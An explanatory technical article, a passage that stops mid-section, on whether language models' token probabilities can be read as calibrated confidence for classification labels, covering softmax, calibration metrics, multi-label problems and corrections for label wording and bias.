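# Can a language model's token probabilities be read as calibrated confidence in each label?

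## What does a label's token probability measure, and what would make it calibrated?

A language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every token (unit of text) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. People use such models as classifiers by listing labels in the prompt, such as the topics of a news story or the emotions in a message, and taking the label the model writes as its answer. Because the model also computes probabilities for the alternatives, the answer comes with a number that looks like a degree of confidence. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, calls these numbers "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and suggests accepting a classification only above some threshold, such as 90%.

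Such a rule works as intended only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of labels scored 0.9 are correct. Whether a token probability can meet this standard depends first on which event it refers to.

### From a headline to a probability

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial notebook that the company has since archived, includes an example in which a model classifies headlines as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. The prompt instructs the model to return only the category name. One of the headlines is "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut".

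The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, each of them a word or part of a word. A neural network processes the tokens, and its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one:

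$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including thousands of tokens unrelated to the four categories. Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, called the "logprob". A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. For the tennis headline, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave "Art" a logprob of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" a logprob of −4.278, or 1.39%. All other tokens together made up the remaining 1.4% or so.

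Logprobs determine the differences between logits, but not the logits themselves. Dividing the softmax formula for one token by the formula for another cancels the sum and leaves $p_i/p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. The logprobs of "Art" and "Sports" differ by 4.25, so their logits also differ by 4.25, which makes "Art" about 70 times as probable as "Sports". But both logits could be high or both low, since adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary would change no probability. This is why *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) describes logits as meaningful only in relation to each other. A label's share of the probability at one step depends on the competing tokens as much as on the label itself.

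Some labels take more than one token. For a headline about a mayor in the same notebook, the most probable token was the whole word "Politics" and the runner-up was the fragment "Polit", which would have needed a further token to complete it. Language models write by autoregressive decoding, one token at a time, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability therefore gives the probability of a longer output as a product:

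$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $w_t$ the token at step $t$. Suppose a label "Public health" consists of two tokens, that "Public" has probability 0.6, and that "health" has probability 0.9 once "Public" stands there. The label as a whole then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With logprobs one adds instead of multiplying: −0.511 and −0.105 make −0.616, the logarithm of 0.54. The 0.9 in this example is a conditional probability. It describes what follows "Public", and gives no indication of how well a health label fits the story. The same caution applies to a second label in a list, whose probability presupposes the first.

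Users cannot always see these numbers. The limit is five alternatives at each step in OpenAI's notebook and twenty in Google's guide, so a label ranked below the limit has no visible score. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that access is becoming less uniform across closed commercial models, and that in several model families the newest release returns no logprobs. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, mention a substitute, which is to draw many answers from the model and count how often each label appears. Running the tennis prompt 100 times, with each answer sampled from the model's own probabilities, should give "Art" about 97 times.

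### Two events with different probabilities

The 97.23% is the probability that the first token of the answer is "Art", given this prompt. Someone who wants to tag the headline needs the label confidence, which is the probability that the label Art applies to it. That could reasonably be close to 1 for both Art and Sports, since OpenAI itself describes the headline as a combination of both themes. The 1.39% for Sports is unobjectionable as a forecast of what a model will write when it may name only one category, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of whether the story has to do with sports.

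Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that the log-probabilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, represent uncertainty over tokens, which are ways of expressing a claim, and not over the claim itself. Some of their arithmetic questions had many correct answers, such as a request to name any prime number below 208. A model that chose evenly among all 46 such primes would give each a probability of about 2%, although every one is certain to be correct. On these questions, GPT-3's probabilities were far lower than the share of its answers that were right, and the two differed by an average of 33.7 percentage points over groups of answers. On multiplication and division questions with a unique answer, the gap was 9.4 points. Splitting probability among correct answers must explain some of the difference between these gaps, but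 not necessarily all of it, because the many-answer questions were also easier for GPT-3.

A label's token probability equals the probability that the label is correct if three conditions hold. First, the task must be single-label, meaning that exactly one label is correct for each input. Second, each label must correspond to one token, with no other way of writing it. Third, for each kind of input, the model must give each label a probability equal to how often that label is correct.

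A multiple-choice question with the options A, B, C and D nearly meets the requirements on the task. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) accept next-token probabilities as a meaningful basis for calibration here, because the entire response is a single token. They contrast this with an open question about the capital of France, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens. The probability of either string alone is not useful, so one would have to add up the probabilities of every string that gives the answer Paris.

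The requirement about frequencies concerns the model, and there is reason to expect some models to come close to meeting it. A base model, trained only to predict the next token of text, learns by minimising log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that expected log loss is lowest only when the model recovers the true conditional probabilities. For example, if "Art" is the right continuation for 60% of headlines of a certain kind, and all other continuations are grouped together, a model that gives "Art" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.696, while one that gives it 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues reason that training should make such easy reductions in loss, and they point to earlier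 evidence that base models are typically calibrated for the next token.

However, that evidence is averaged over many texts, and a model can do well on average while missing the frequencies for particular inputs. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used English passages for which about 40 people had each supplied the next word at every point. It compared the spread of the human answers with the model's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-2, an early base model, differed from the human answers by 0.64 on average, and ChatGPT by 0.76. Two halves of the human group differed from each other by 0.42, so sampling noise accounts for a good part of these distances but not all. The result is a reason not to assume that a model's frequencies are correct, although the models are old and continuing a story is a much freer task than choosing among four topics.

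Wagner and Abend raise a more basic objection. Even a model that matched its training text perfectly would reproduce how often people write something, which differs from how often it is true. Their example, from earlier work, is that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Questions and instructions create another problem because they call for the model's best answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who always predicts heads will be right 70% of the time, while someone who predicts heads in a random 70% of cases will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Training a model to give correct answers therefore rewards it for putting all of its probability on the most likely answer, and that probability then no longer shows how often the coin lands heads.

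Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers report as overconfidence in instruction-tuned models is a category error, because nobody should have expected the probability of a response to equal the probability that it is correct. Their argument is about what the training objective rewards, and how far the two probabilities diverge in real models has to be measured. The distinction also doesn't help users much, since someone who accepts every label with a probability above 0.9 and finds a fifth of them wrong has the same problem whether or not it is called overconfidence.

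All of this applies even when only one label can be right. In a multi-label task, where none, one or several labels may be correct for each input, the two events also differ for a reason that no improvement in the model could remove. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) treats the correct answer as a list of zeros and ones, one for each label. One of its datasets consists of hospital notes and has 8,930 possible medical codes. Neural classifiers built for multi-label tasks usually pass each label's logit through a separate sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which returns a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other labels. The scores for one note can then add up to 0.1 or to 7, whereas softmax probabilities over the same labels always add up to one.

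For example, suppose that 100 headlines all concern both sport and art, and that the reference answers list both labels, with Art first in 70 answers and Sports first in 30. If nothing in the headlines indicates which order to expect, a model that has learned the task perfectly will give "Art" 0.7 and "Sports" 0.3 at the first step. Those are the correct probabilities of coming first, but both labels apply to every headline, so the confidence in each should be 1, and the 0.3 for "Sports" is 0.7 too low. Further training on next tokens would not help, because the model's next-token probabilities are already exactly right. The label's marginal probability does equal 1 here, but it is the total probability of all outputs that contain the label in any position, so it cannot be read from any single step. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) observes that most work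 on deriving confidence from token probabilities has dealt with single-label classification or the score of a whole output, leaving the multi-label case underexplored.

### What calibration requires

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reproduces a table from 1920 in which a forecaster grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a chance between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so these forecasts were somewhat too low. No single forecast could have shown this, because a dry day after a 45% chance of rain is consistent with both a perfectly calibrated forecaster and a badly calibrated one.

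Likewise, we can judge whether the 97.23% for the tennis headline is calibrated only by checking how often answers with about that probability are right. In another example, OpenAI gave gpt-4o an article on Ada Lovelace and two questions that the article only partly covers, and asked whether the article was sufficient to answer them. The model gave more than 99% to "False" for one question and to "True" for the other. OpenAI warns that a high probability indicates certainty in the classification but does not establish that the classification is correct.

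The most common formal definition concerns only the top answer. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the label to which the classifier gives the highest probability, $\hat{P}$ for that probability, and $Y$ for the correct label. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Silva Filho and colleagues caution that this is a weak requirement, since it ignores every label except the one the model ranks highest. For example, a classifier might give A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for every input when their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its confidence in A, its top answer, would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities for B and C would each be off by 0.2.

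Anyone who wants to read a number beside every label needs a definition that applies to every label. Henning and colleagues give one for multi-label tasks. With $s_c$ for the score of label $c$, and $Y_c = 1$ if the label applies,

$$P(Y_c = 1 \mid s_c = p) = p \quad \text{for every label } c \text{ and every } p.$$

The scores of different labels need not add up to a fixed total, because each label is tested separately. The ideal model of the 100 headlines fails the test for Sports, because the label applies to all of the inputs for which the model gives Sports 0.3, rather than 30% of them.

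In practice there are never enough cases with exactly the same score, so researchers sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency over the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \,\bigl|\, \text{share right in bin } m - \text{mean confidence in bin } m \,\bigr|$$

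where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. Take 100 answers, 50 with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 60% are right. The gap is 0.1 in one bin and 0 in the other, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. For a single label in a multi-label task the calculation is the same, with "the label applies" in place of "the answer is right", although the choice of bins becomes delicate when a label is rare.

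A forecaster can achieve a low ECE without knowing anything about the individual answers. Of the 100 answers, 70 are right. A forecaster who knows only this overall frequency, the base rate, could give every answer a confidence of 0.7 and achieve an ECE of exactly 0. Accuracy, the proportion of answers that are right, stays at 70% because the answers have not changed. But the confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them.

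The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The base-rate forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as pure guessing, while the original scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.62. AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving all the scores, to 0.45 and 0.3, would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but raise the ECE from 0.05 to 0.325.

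Two further measures, the Brier score and log loss, reflect both properties. The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$ over all predictions, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Log loss is the average over all predictions of $-\ln p$ when the answer is right and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is wrong. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

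| Measure | Confidence 0.9 or 0.6 | Confidence 0.7 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Log loss | 0.609 | 0.611 |

The base-rate forecaster has a better ECE than the original scores but a slightly worse Brier score and log loss. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes the Brier score as the sum of a calibration term, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, and a refinement term, which shrinks as the observed frequencies in the groups approach 0 or 1. These terms are 0.005 and 0.200 for the original scores, and 0 and 0.210 for the base-rate forecaster. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) instead writes the Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the Brier score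 of always stating the base rate. For the original scores, that gives 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. The information in the ranking lowers the Brier score by 0.010, and the overconfidence at 0.9 raises it by 0.005. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would remove that 0.005 without changing the AUROC.

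## Why does a high share for one option limit the others?

For the tennis headline, gpt-4o-mini gave 97.23% to "Art", which left 2.77% for "Sports" and every other token in the vocabulary. "Sports" could not have risen above 2.77% without taking probability from "Art", however strongly the headline related to sport. Ma and colleagues make the general point that a model with 60% confidence in one label must spread the remaining 40% over the competing options, whatever its confidence in them. Even if two labels both certainly apply, their probabilities cannot both be close to 100%.

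The probabilities at each step are jointly normalised, meaning that they sum to one, so one can rise only if others fall. The softmax function enforces this by dividing each option's exponentiated logit by the sum of the exponentiated logits of all options. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a change in the input raises only the first label's logit, by 1. Its exponentiated logit grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72, and after division by the new total the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The second and third labels lose about half their probability even though their logits did not change.

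*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) connects softmax to a standard model of choice in economics. If you add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's logit and pick the option with the highest total, each option wins with exactly its softmax probability. An option's share is therefore its probability of winning a contest that has only one winner. An option that comes a strong second every time has a share of almost zero, as does one that always comes last.

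### What softmax removes

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^c$. *AutoTool* (2025) also proves in an appendix that if two sets of logits give the same probabilities, they differ only by a constant. Softmax therefore removes only the overall level of the logits.

In a classifier built for multi-label tasks, with a separate sigmoid for each label, the level is what matters. Here are two pairs of logits, each 0.405 apart:

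| Logits | Softmax over the pair | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| 5.405 and 5 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.996 and 0.993 |
| −5 and −5.405 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.007 and 0.004 |

If we apply a sigmoid to each score, the first pair means that both labels almost certainly apply, and the second means that almost certainly neither does. Softmax gives 60/40 for both pairs, so someone who sees only the shares can't tell the two cases apart.

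Putting a language model's logits through sigmoids does not give a meaningful confidence for each label, because next-token training does not set the logits' overall level. A multi-label classifier's logits have a meaningful level only because training penalises a sigmoid score of 0.993 for a label that does not apply. Next-token training has no such penalty. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. The gradient of that loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, with one subtracted for the token that actually came next. These gradients sum to 1 − 1 = 0 over the vocabulary, so the loss does not push the level up or down, though the level may still drift as a side effect of other changes in the network.

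Some developers add a term to the training loss that controls the softmax denominator, $Z$. The loss in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open language model, includes a small penalty called z-loss, equal to $10^{-4} \cdot \log^2 Z$, which is meant to keep the logits from growing too large and destabilising training. It pulls $\log Z$ towards zero for every input, whether many labels apply or none. If $\log Z$ were exactly zero, each logit would be the logarithm of the token's probability. A sigmoid would then turn a probability of $p$ into $p/(1+p)$, so a 60/40 split would become 0.375 and 0.286, and no label could score above 0.5.

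Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that the overall level of the logits is informative all the same. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name an American president, the most probable name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned many. The top answer to a question about the fate of the universe had a much higher probability, which they attribute to the model having learned only one hypothesis. They propose that large logits reflect evidence accumulated in training, so the level could separate a model that has learned several answers from one that has learned none. In support, they split the training loss into several terms, one of which penalises large logits. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the total loss unchanged, so the other terms must cancel any penalty that one term puts on such a shift. This undermines their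 explanation more than their measure. The level might well correlate with familiarity because of how a network computes its logits, and they report that the measure is useful in practice. Anyone who wanted to read it as confidence in a label would first have to test it against known answers.

### Both labels or neither

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates the problem with an image classifier that has two classes, cat and dog. When given a photograph of a cat and a dog together, the classifier detects the features of both and returns 0.5 for each. This looks like uncertainty, although 0.9 for each might have been appropriate. When given a picture of a cactus, it returns 0.15 and 0.85. Neither label applies, but the two scores have to sum to one, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more.

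These examples are invented, and Fakour and colleagues also cite work in which deep image classifiers gave unfamiliar pictures relatively low confidence. With two classes, though, the higher softmax score can't fall below 0.5. The least confident output possible for the cactus is therefore 0.5 for each class, the same as for the photograph with both animals.

*Semantic Channel and Shannon's Channel Mutually Match for Multi-Label Classification* (Lu, 2018) distinguishes a label's statistical probability, which is how often people select it, from its logical probability, which is how often it is true. Statistical probabilities sum to one because each selection picks one label, but logical probabilities need not. In Lu's example, "young" means aged 15 to 35, "adult" means 18 or over, and "juvenile" means under 18. Everyone is either an adult or a juvenile, so the logical probabilities of those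 two labels sum to one. If 30% of people are young, the total for all three is 1.3. The statistical probabilities might be 0.2 for "young", 0.5 for "adult" and 0.3 for "juvenile". The statistical probability of "young" could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, depending on how often speakers prefer it to another label that is equally true.

The labels "young" and "adult" are both true of a 25-year-old. Lu's rule is to choose the most informative true label, meaning the one that applies to the fewest people. If fewer people are young than adult, a speaker following this rule would call every 25-year-old "young". A language model that had learned perfectly from such speakers would give "adult" a share of zero, even though the person is certainly an adult.

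Bangla provides a test because it has three words for "you": the formal *apni*, the familiar *tumi* and the intimate *tui*. *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) contains 590 questions about which word suits a given situation. Annotators accepted only one word for 433 questions and two for the other 157. The prompt asked for a single letter, A, B or C. For six models with accessible logprobs, the researchers computed each letter's share of the three letters' total probability. In five of the six, the top letter's median share was 1.00 on the questions with two acceptable answers, the same as on the questions with one. The exception was Llama 3 8B, with a median of 0.54.

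Joint normalisation alone cannot explain this result, since it would have allowed 0.5 for each acceptable form. Sijan and colleagues treat the result as a calibration failure, arguing that the top share should be lower when two answers are acceptable. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to predict which form people will use. If they are meant to show whether each form is acceptable, however, a score of 1.00 for the top option may be correct. The error is then the near-zero score for the other acceptable form, and 0.5 would have been too low for both.

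### Adding an option

If we add a third label to the 60/40 model and give it the same logit as the first, the weights are in the ratio 1.5 : 1 : 1.5 and the probabilities become 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. In general, adding a label with probability $q$ multiplies every existing probability by $1 - q$, here 0.625. The input and the evidence for the first label haven't changed, but a user who accepts labels above 50% would now reject the first label.

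In open-ended text, far more completions compete, as with the prime numbers below 208. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 as the completion of a statement about what a computer is not, although the word makes the statement true.

In the arithmetic above, the ratio between the original two labels stays at 60 to 40, a property that choice theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from softmax if the old logits stay the same, but naming a new option in a real prompt changes the model's input, and with it all the logits. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) gave a system customer queries and news items with two options, the correct label and its strongest wrong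 rival. They then added a third option and measured the change in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the first two probabilities. They limited this analysis to the roughly one item in four where both labels had a non-negligible probability.

The comparison covered three systems. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then normalises the scores. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is an ordinary base model that was given all the options in its prompt. The table gives the root-mean-square shifts on the two datasets of customer queries, and shows what a shift at the upper end of each range would do to a 60/40 split between the two original labels.

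| System | Shift in log-odds | A share of 60% could become |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 59% or 61% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 47% or 72% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 33% or 82% |

Kev-4B behaves almost as the arithmetic predicts, but the arithmetic predicts the base model's behavior poorly. With only the two original options, the base model was right on 55% of these difficult items, so its preferences were weak to begin with, and a larger model may well be steadier. But Jev, which was right on 73%, also shifted by more than it varies between identical calls, even when the added option was an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. A share that small takes almost nothing from the other options, so the added option's presence on the list must have changed how the model scored the rest.

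The shifts can also reduce dilution. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's average probability would have fallen from 0.656 to about 0.49 if the scores had stayed fixed. In Jev it fell only to 0.640, because the paraphrase's share came mainly from the wording it duplicated. Longer lists produced larger shifts. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the typical shift was about 1, enough to move a probability of 0.70 to anywhere from 0.46 to 0.86.

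These shifts seldom changed the answer. On one of the datasets, adding a third option that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6% of all items. Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern when they asked language models to choose between investments. Adding an asset that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but the order of preference was relatively stable. This is a minor problem for anyone who needs only the best label, but a threshold chosen with one list of labels may be wrong for another. Rajput and colleagues advise resetting the threshold whenever the list changes.

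### Dividing by the vocabulary or by the listed labels

The number beside a label also depends on which competitors its denominator includes. A programming interface reports shares of the whole vocabulary. Many researchers then divide by the total for the permitted labels, as in this formula from *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025):

$$\hat{P}(o) = \frac{P(o \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{\omega \in \Omega} P(\omega \mid \text{prompt})}$$

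where $\Omega$ is the set of listed outcomes. Suppose "Sports" has 6% of the whole vocabulary's probability and "Art" 4%, and the other 90% belongs to tokens such as "The" or "This", with which the model might begin a full sentence. Dividing by the listed labels gives 60% and 40%.

The 6% combines the model's preference among the labels with its tendency to answer in some other format. A low value may therefore mean only that the model was about to write "This headline is about sports". The 60% isolates the preference, but it doesn't show that nine-tenths of the probability lay outside the list. A second headline for which the model gave 60% to "Sports" and 40% to "Art" across the whole vocabulary would give the same result. Buchanan and Foster call the total probability of the listed options the completeness index. It is 0.10 for the first headline and 1 for the second. Multiplying the first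 headline's index by its 60% gives the original 6%, so reporting both numbers loses no information.

When the index is very low, the renormalised shares may reflect little more than noise. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes a multiple-choice case in which most of the probability lay on irrelevant tokens, and each of the four answer letters had a share of 0.25 after renormalisation. A reader would mistake this for the result of a comparison that found the four answers equally good.

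When only the most probable tokens are visible, a label can score 1.0 even if the model gave it less than half of the probability. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how models classify moral values in text, uses the labels 0 and 1 and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If the label the model did not choose is missing from the 20 most probable tokens, the chosen label receives a score of 1.0. Suppose the model chose "1" with a probability of 0.45. The missing "0" could have had at most about 0.03, so the exact rescaled score would be at least 0.94, and rounding it up to 1.0 does little harm. The bigger problem is that the score hides the more than half of the probability that went to tokens other than 0 and 1. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) avoids this by adding an entry called "other" for the probability not assigned to the visible tokens.

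Another easy coding mistake is to apply softmax to probabilities instead of logits or logprobs. Some earlier work did this, and *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* points out that it pushes small values towards equality. For example, it turns 0.06 and 0.04 into 50.5% and 49.5% instead of 60% and 40%.

The choice of denominator matters much less when the prompt reliably elicits labels. Ma and colleagues put ten worked examples in each prompt and found little difference between shares of the label set and shares of the vocabulary, because most of the highest logits belonged to label tokens. With either denominator, a higher share for one label leaves less for the others.

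### When the shares should sum to one

Sometimes the options should compete. If a patient has one of four blood groups, and the probability of group A is 60%, then the probabilities of the other three must total 40%. Evidence for A is evidence against the rest, and separate scores of 0.9 for both A and B would contradict each other. According to Lu, statistical and logical probability coincide when the labels cover every case without overlapping and people always use them correctly. For such a task, it is reasonable in principle to read a label's share as confidence in that label. Joint normalisation guarantees only that the shares have the correct total, so a model could still give 60/40 where the true frequencies are 90/10.

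Gaps are easier to fix than overlaps. Cat and dog exclude each other as descriptions of a single animal, but they leave out the cactus, which an additional option such as "neither" would cover. Removing overlaps requires redefining the options. For the tennis headline, the options "sports only", "art only", "both" and "neither" exclude each other and cover every case. If a model gave them probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.05, the confidence in Sports would be 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 and the confidence in Art 0.15 + 0.70 = 0.85. These add up to 1.65, even though the four probabilities sum to one. However, the number of options doubles with every label, so one of the datasets that Ma and colleagues used, which has 11 emotions, would need 2,048 options.

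## How do a label's wording, length and letter change its probability?

Different ways of writing the same label compete for probability at one step, just as different labels do. If "computer" and "PC" would both complete an answer, a language model divides the probability of one idea between two strings, and a user who looks up "computer" sees only part of it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*.

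In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but "bathtub" is a much more common way of giving nearly the same answer, and it takes probability from "whirlpool bath". In another, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when the rarer "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

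### Correcting for rare wordings

Holtzman and colleagues proposed to divide each answer's probability by its prior likelihood, which is how probable the same string would be without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt and $x_0$ is a short ending such as "? the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after $x$ and 0.00001 after $x_0$, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is twice as probable as "whirlpool bath" after the full prompt. Dividing each label's first probability by its second gives 200 for "whirlpool bath" and 40 for "puddle", so "whirlpool bath" ranks higher after the correction.

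With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions.

The ratio can sometimes help to choose an answer, but it is not a confidence. A value of 200 cannot be a probability, and rescaling the ratios to sum to one would only show how much the question raised each answer's probability relative to the others. The division can also discard useful information. If 80% of a company's messages are complaints, a model has good reason to give "complaint" a high probability before reading the message, but the division lowers the label's score because of it.

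*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when competition between wordings can change a model's answer. It starts from the total probability of the listed answers, which Buchanan and Foster call the completeness index. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. All other strings share the remaining 0.10, so even if every one of them meant "puddle", the total for that meaning would be only 0.45. In general, competition between wordings can't change the top answer if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. It can still distort the confidence, because the total probability of all strings meaning "whirlpool bath" could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

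Listing the answers in the prompt is a simple way to raise their total probability. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing models the answers without the question raised the total from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points, but raised accuracy by about 12. The list mainly determines which strings the model will use, and the question helps it choose among them.

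A higher total probability across the answer choices did not always bring higher accuracy. For the instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the two rose together across prompts. For two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, accuracy tended to fall as the total rose, perhaps because a bare question is most like the text they were trained on. Dividing each answer's probability by its prior likelihood helped when the prompt left out the answers, but generally made the two instruction-tuned models less accurate when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend that prompts for instruction-tuned models list the answers and that the resulting probabilities be left uncorrected.

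These models are old, and classification prompts now normally list the labels, so synonyms outside the list should seldom change the answer. Synonyms on the list are a bigger problem because two of them still split the probability of one idea, as happened in Jev when Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase.

### Label words that win whatever the input

A model can favor one label over another even when both are listed. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) had five models classify sentences by sentiment, using other pairs of opposites in place of the labels "positive" and "negative". Worked examples in the prompt showed which word stood for which sentiment. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B are autoregressive, and the other three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes.

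Changing only the label words can make a model give almost the same answer for every sentence. Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 each classified 200 test sentences, half of them positive, with eight examples in the prompt. When the labels were "strong" for positive and "weak" for negative, Llama 3 answered "strong" for 59% of the sentences and Qwen3.5 for 48%. When the labels were "kind" and "cruel", they answered "kind" for 99% and 100%.

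In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration to correct for a label's advantage. The method estimates that advantage by giving the model a content-free input, such as a blank, then adjusts the scores so that all labels would be equally probable for that input. Suppose a model gives "kind" 0.8 and "cruel" 0.2 for the blank, and 0.7 and 0.3 for a real sentence. Dividing the sentence's scores by the blank's gives 0.875 and 1.5, which rescale to 0.37 and 0.63. The corrected answer is "cruel", because that word is more probable for the sentence than for the blank.

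The content-free correction works only if a label has the same advantage on a blank input as on real ones. Guo and Yuan tested it in 45 conditions where the scores favoured one label almost regardless of the sentence. It restored a balanced split between the labels in 16 conditions, and a correction by prior likelihood did so in 4. Subtracting the average log-odds over all the test sentences restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. So in most conditions the scores still contained information about the sentence, hidden by a constant offset that correcting with a blank input had not removed.

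Subtracting the batch average also removes real imbalances. If 95% of incoming messages were positive, it would cause many of them to be labeled negative. The counts also come from prompts with worked examples and include three diffusion models, so they may not apply to an assistant that receives only instructions.

### Labels of several tokens

A label with several tokens needs a rule for combining their probabilities. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared such rules on five datasets. One of the datasets, SST-5, has five sentiment labels, including the opposites "very positive" and "very negative", which begin with the same token.

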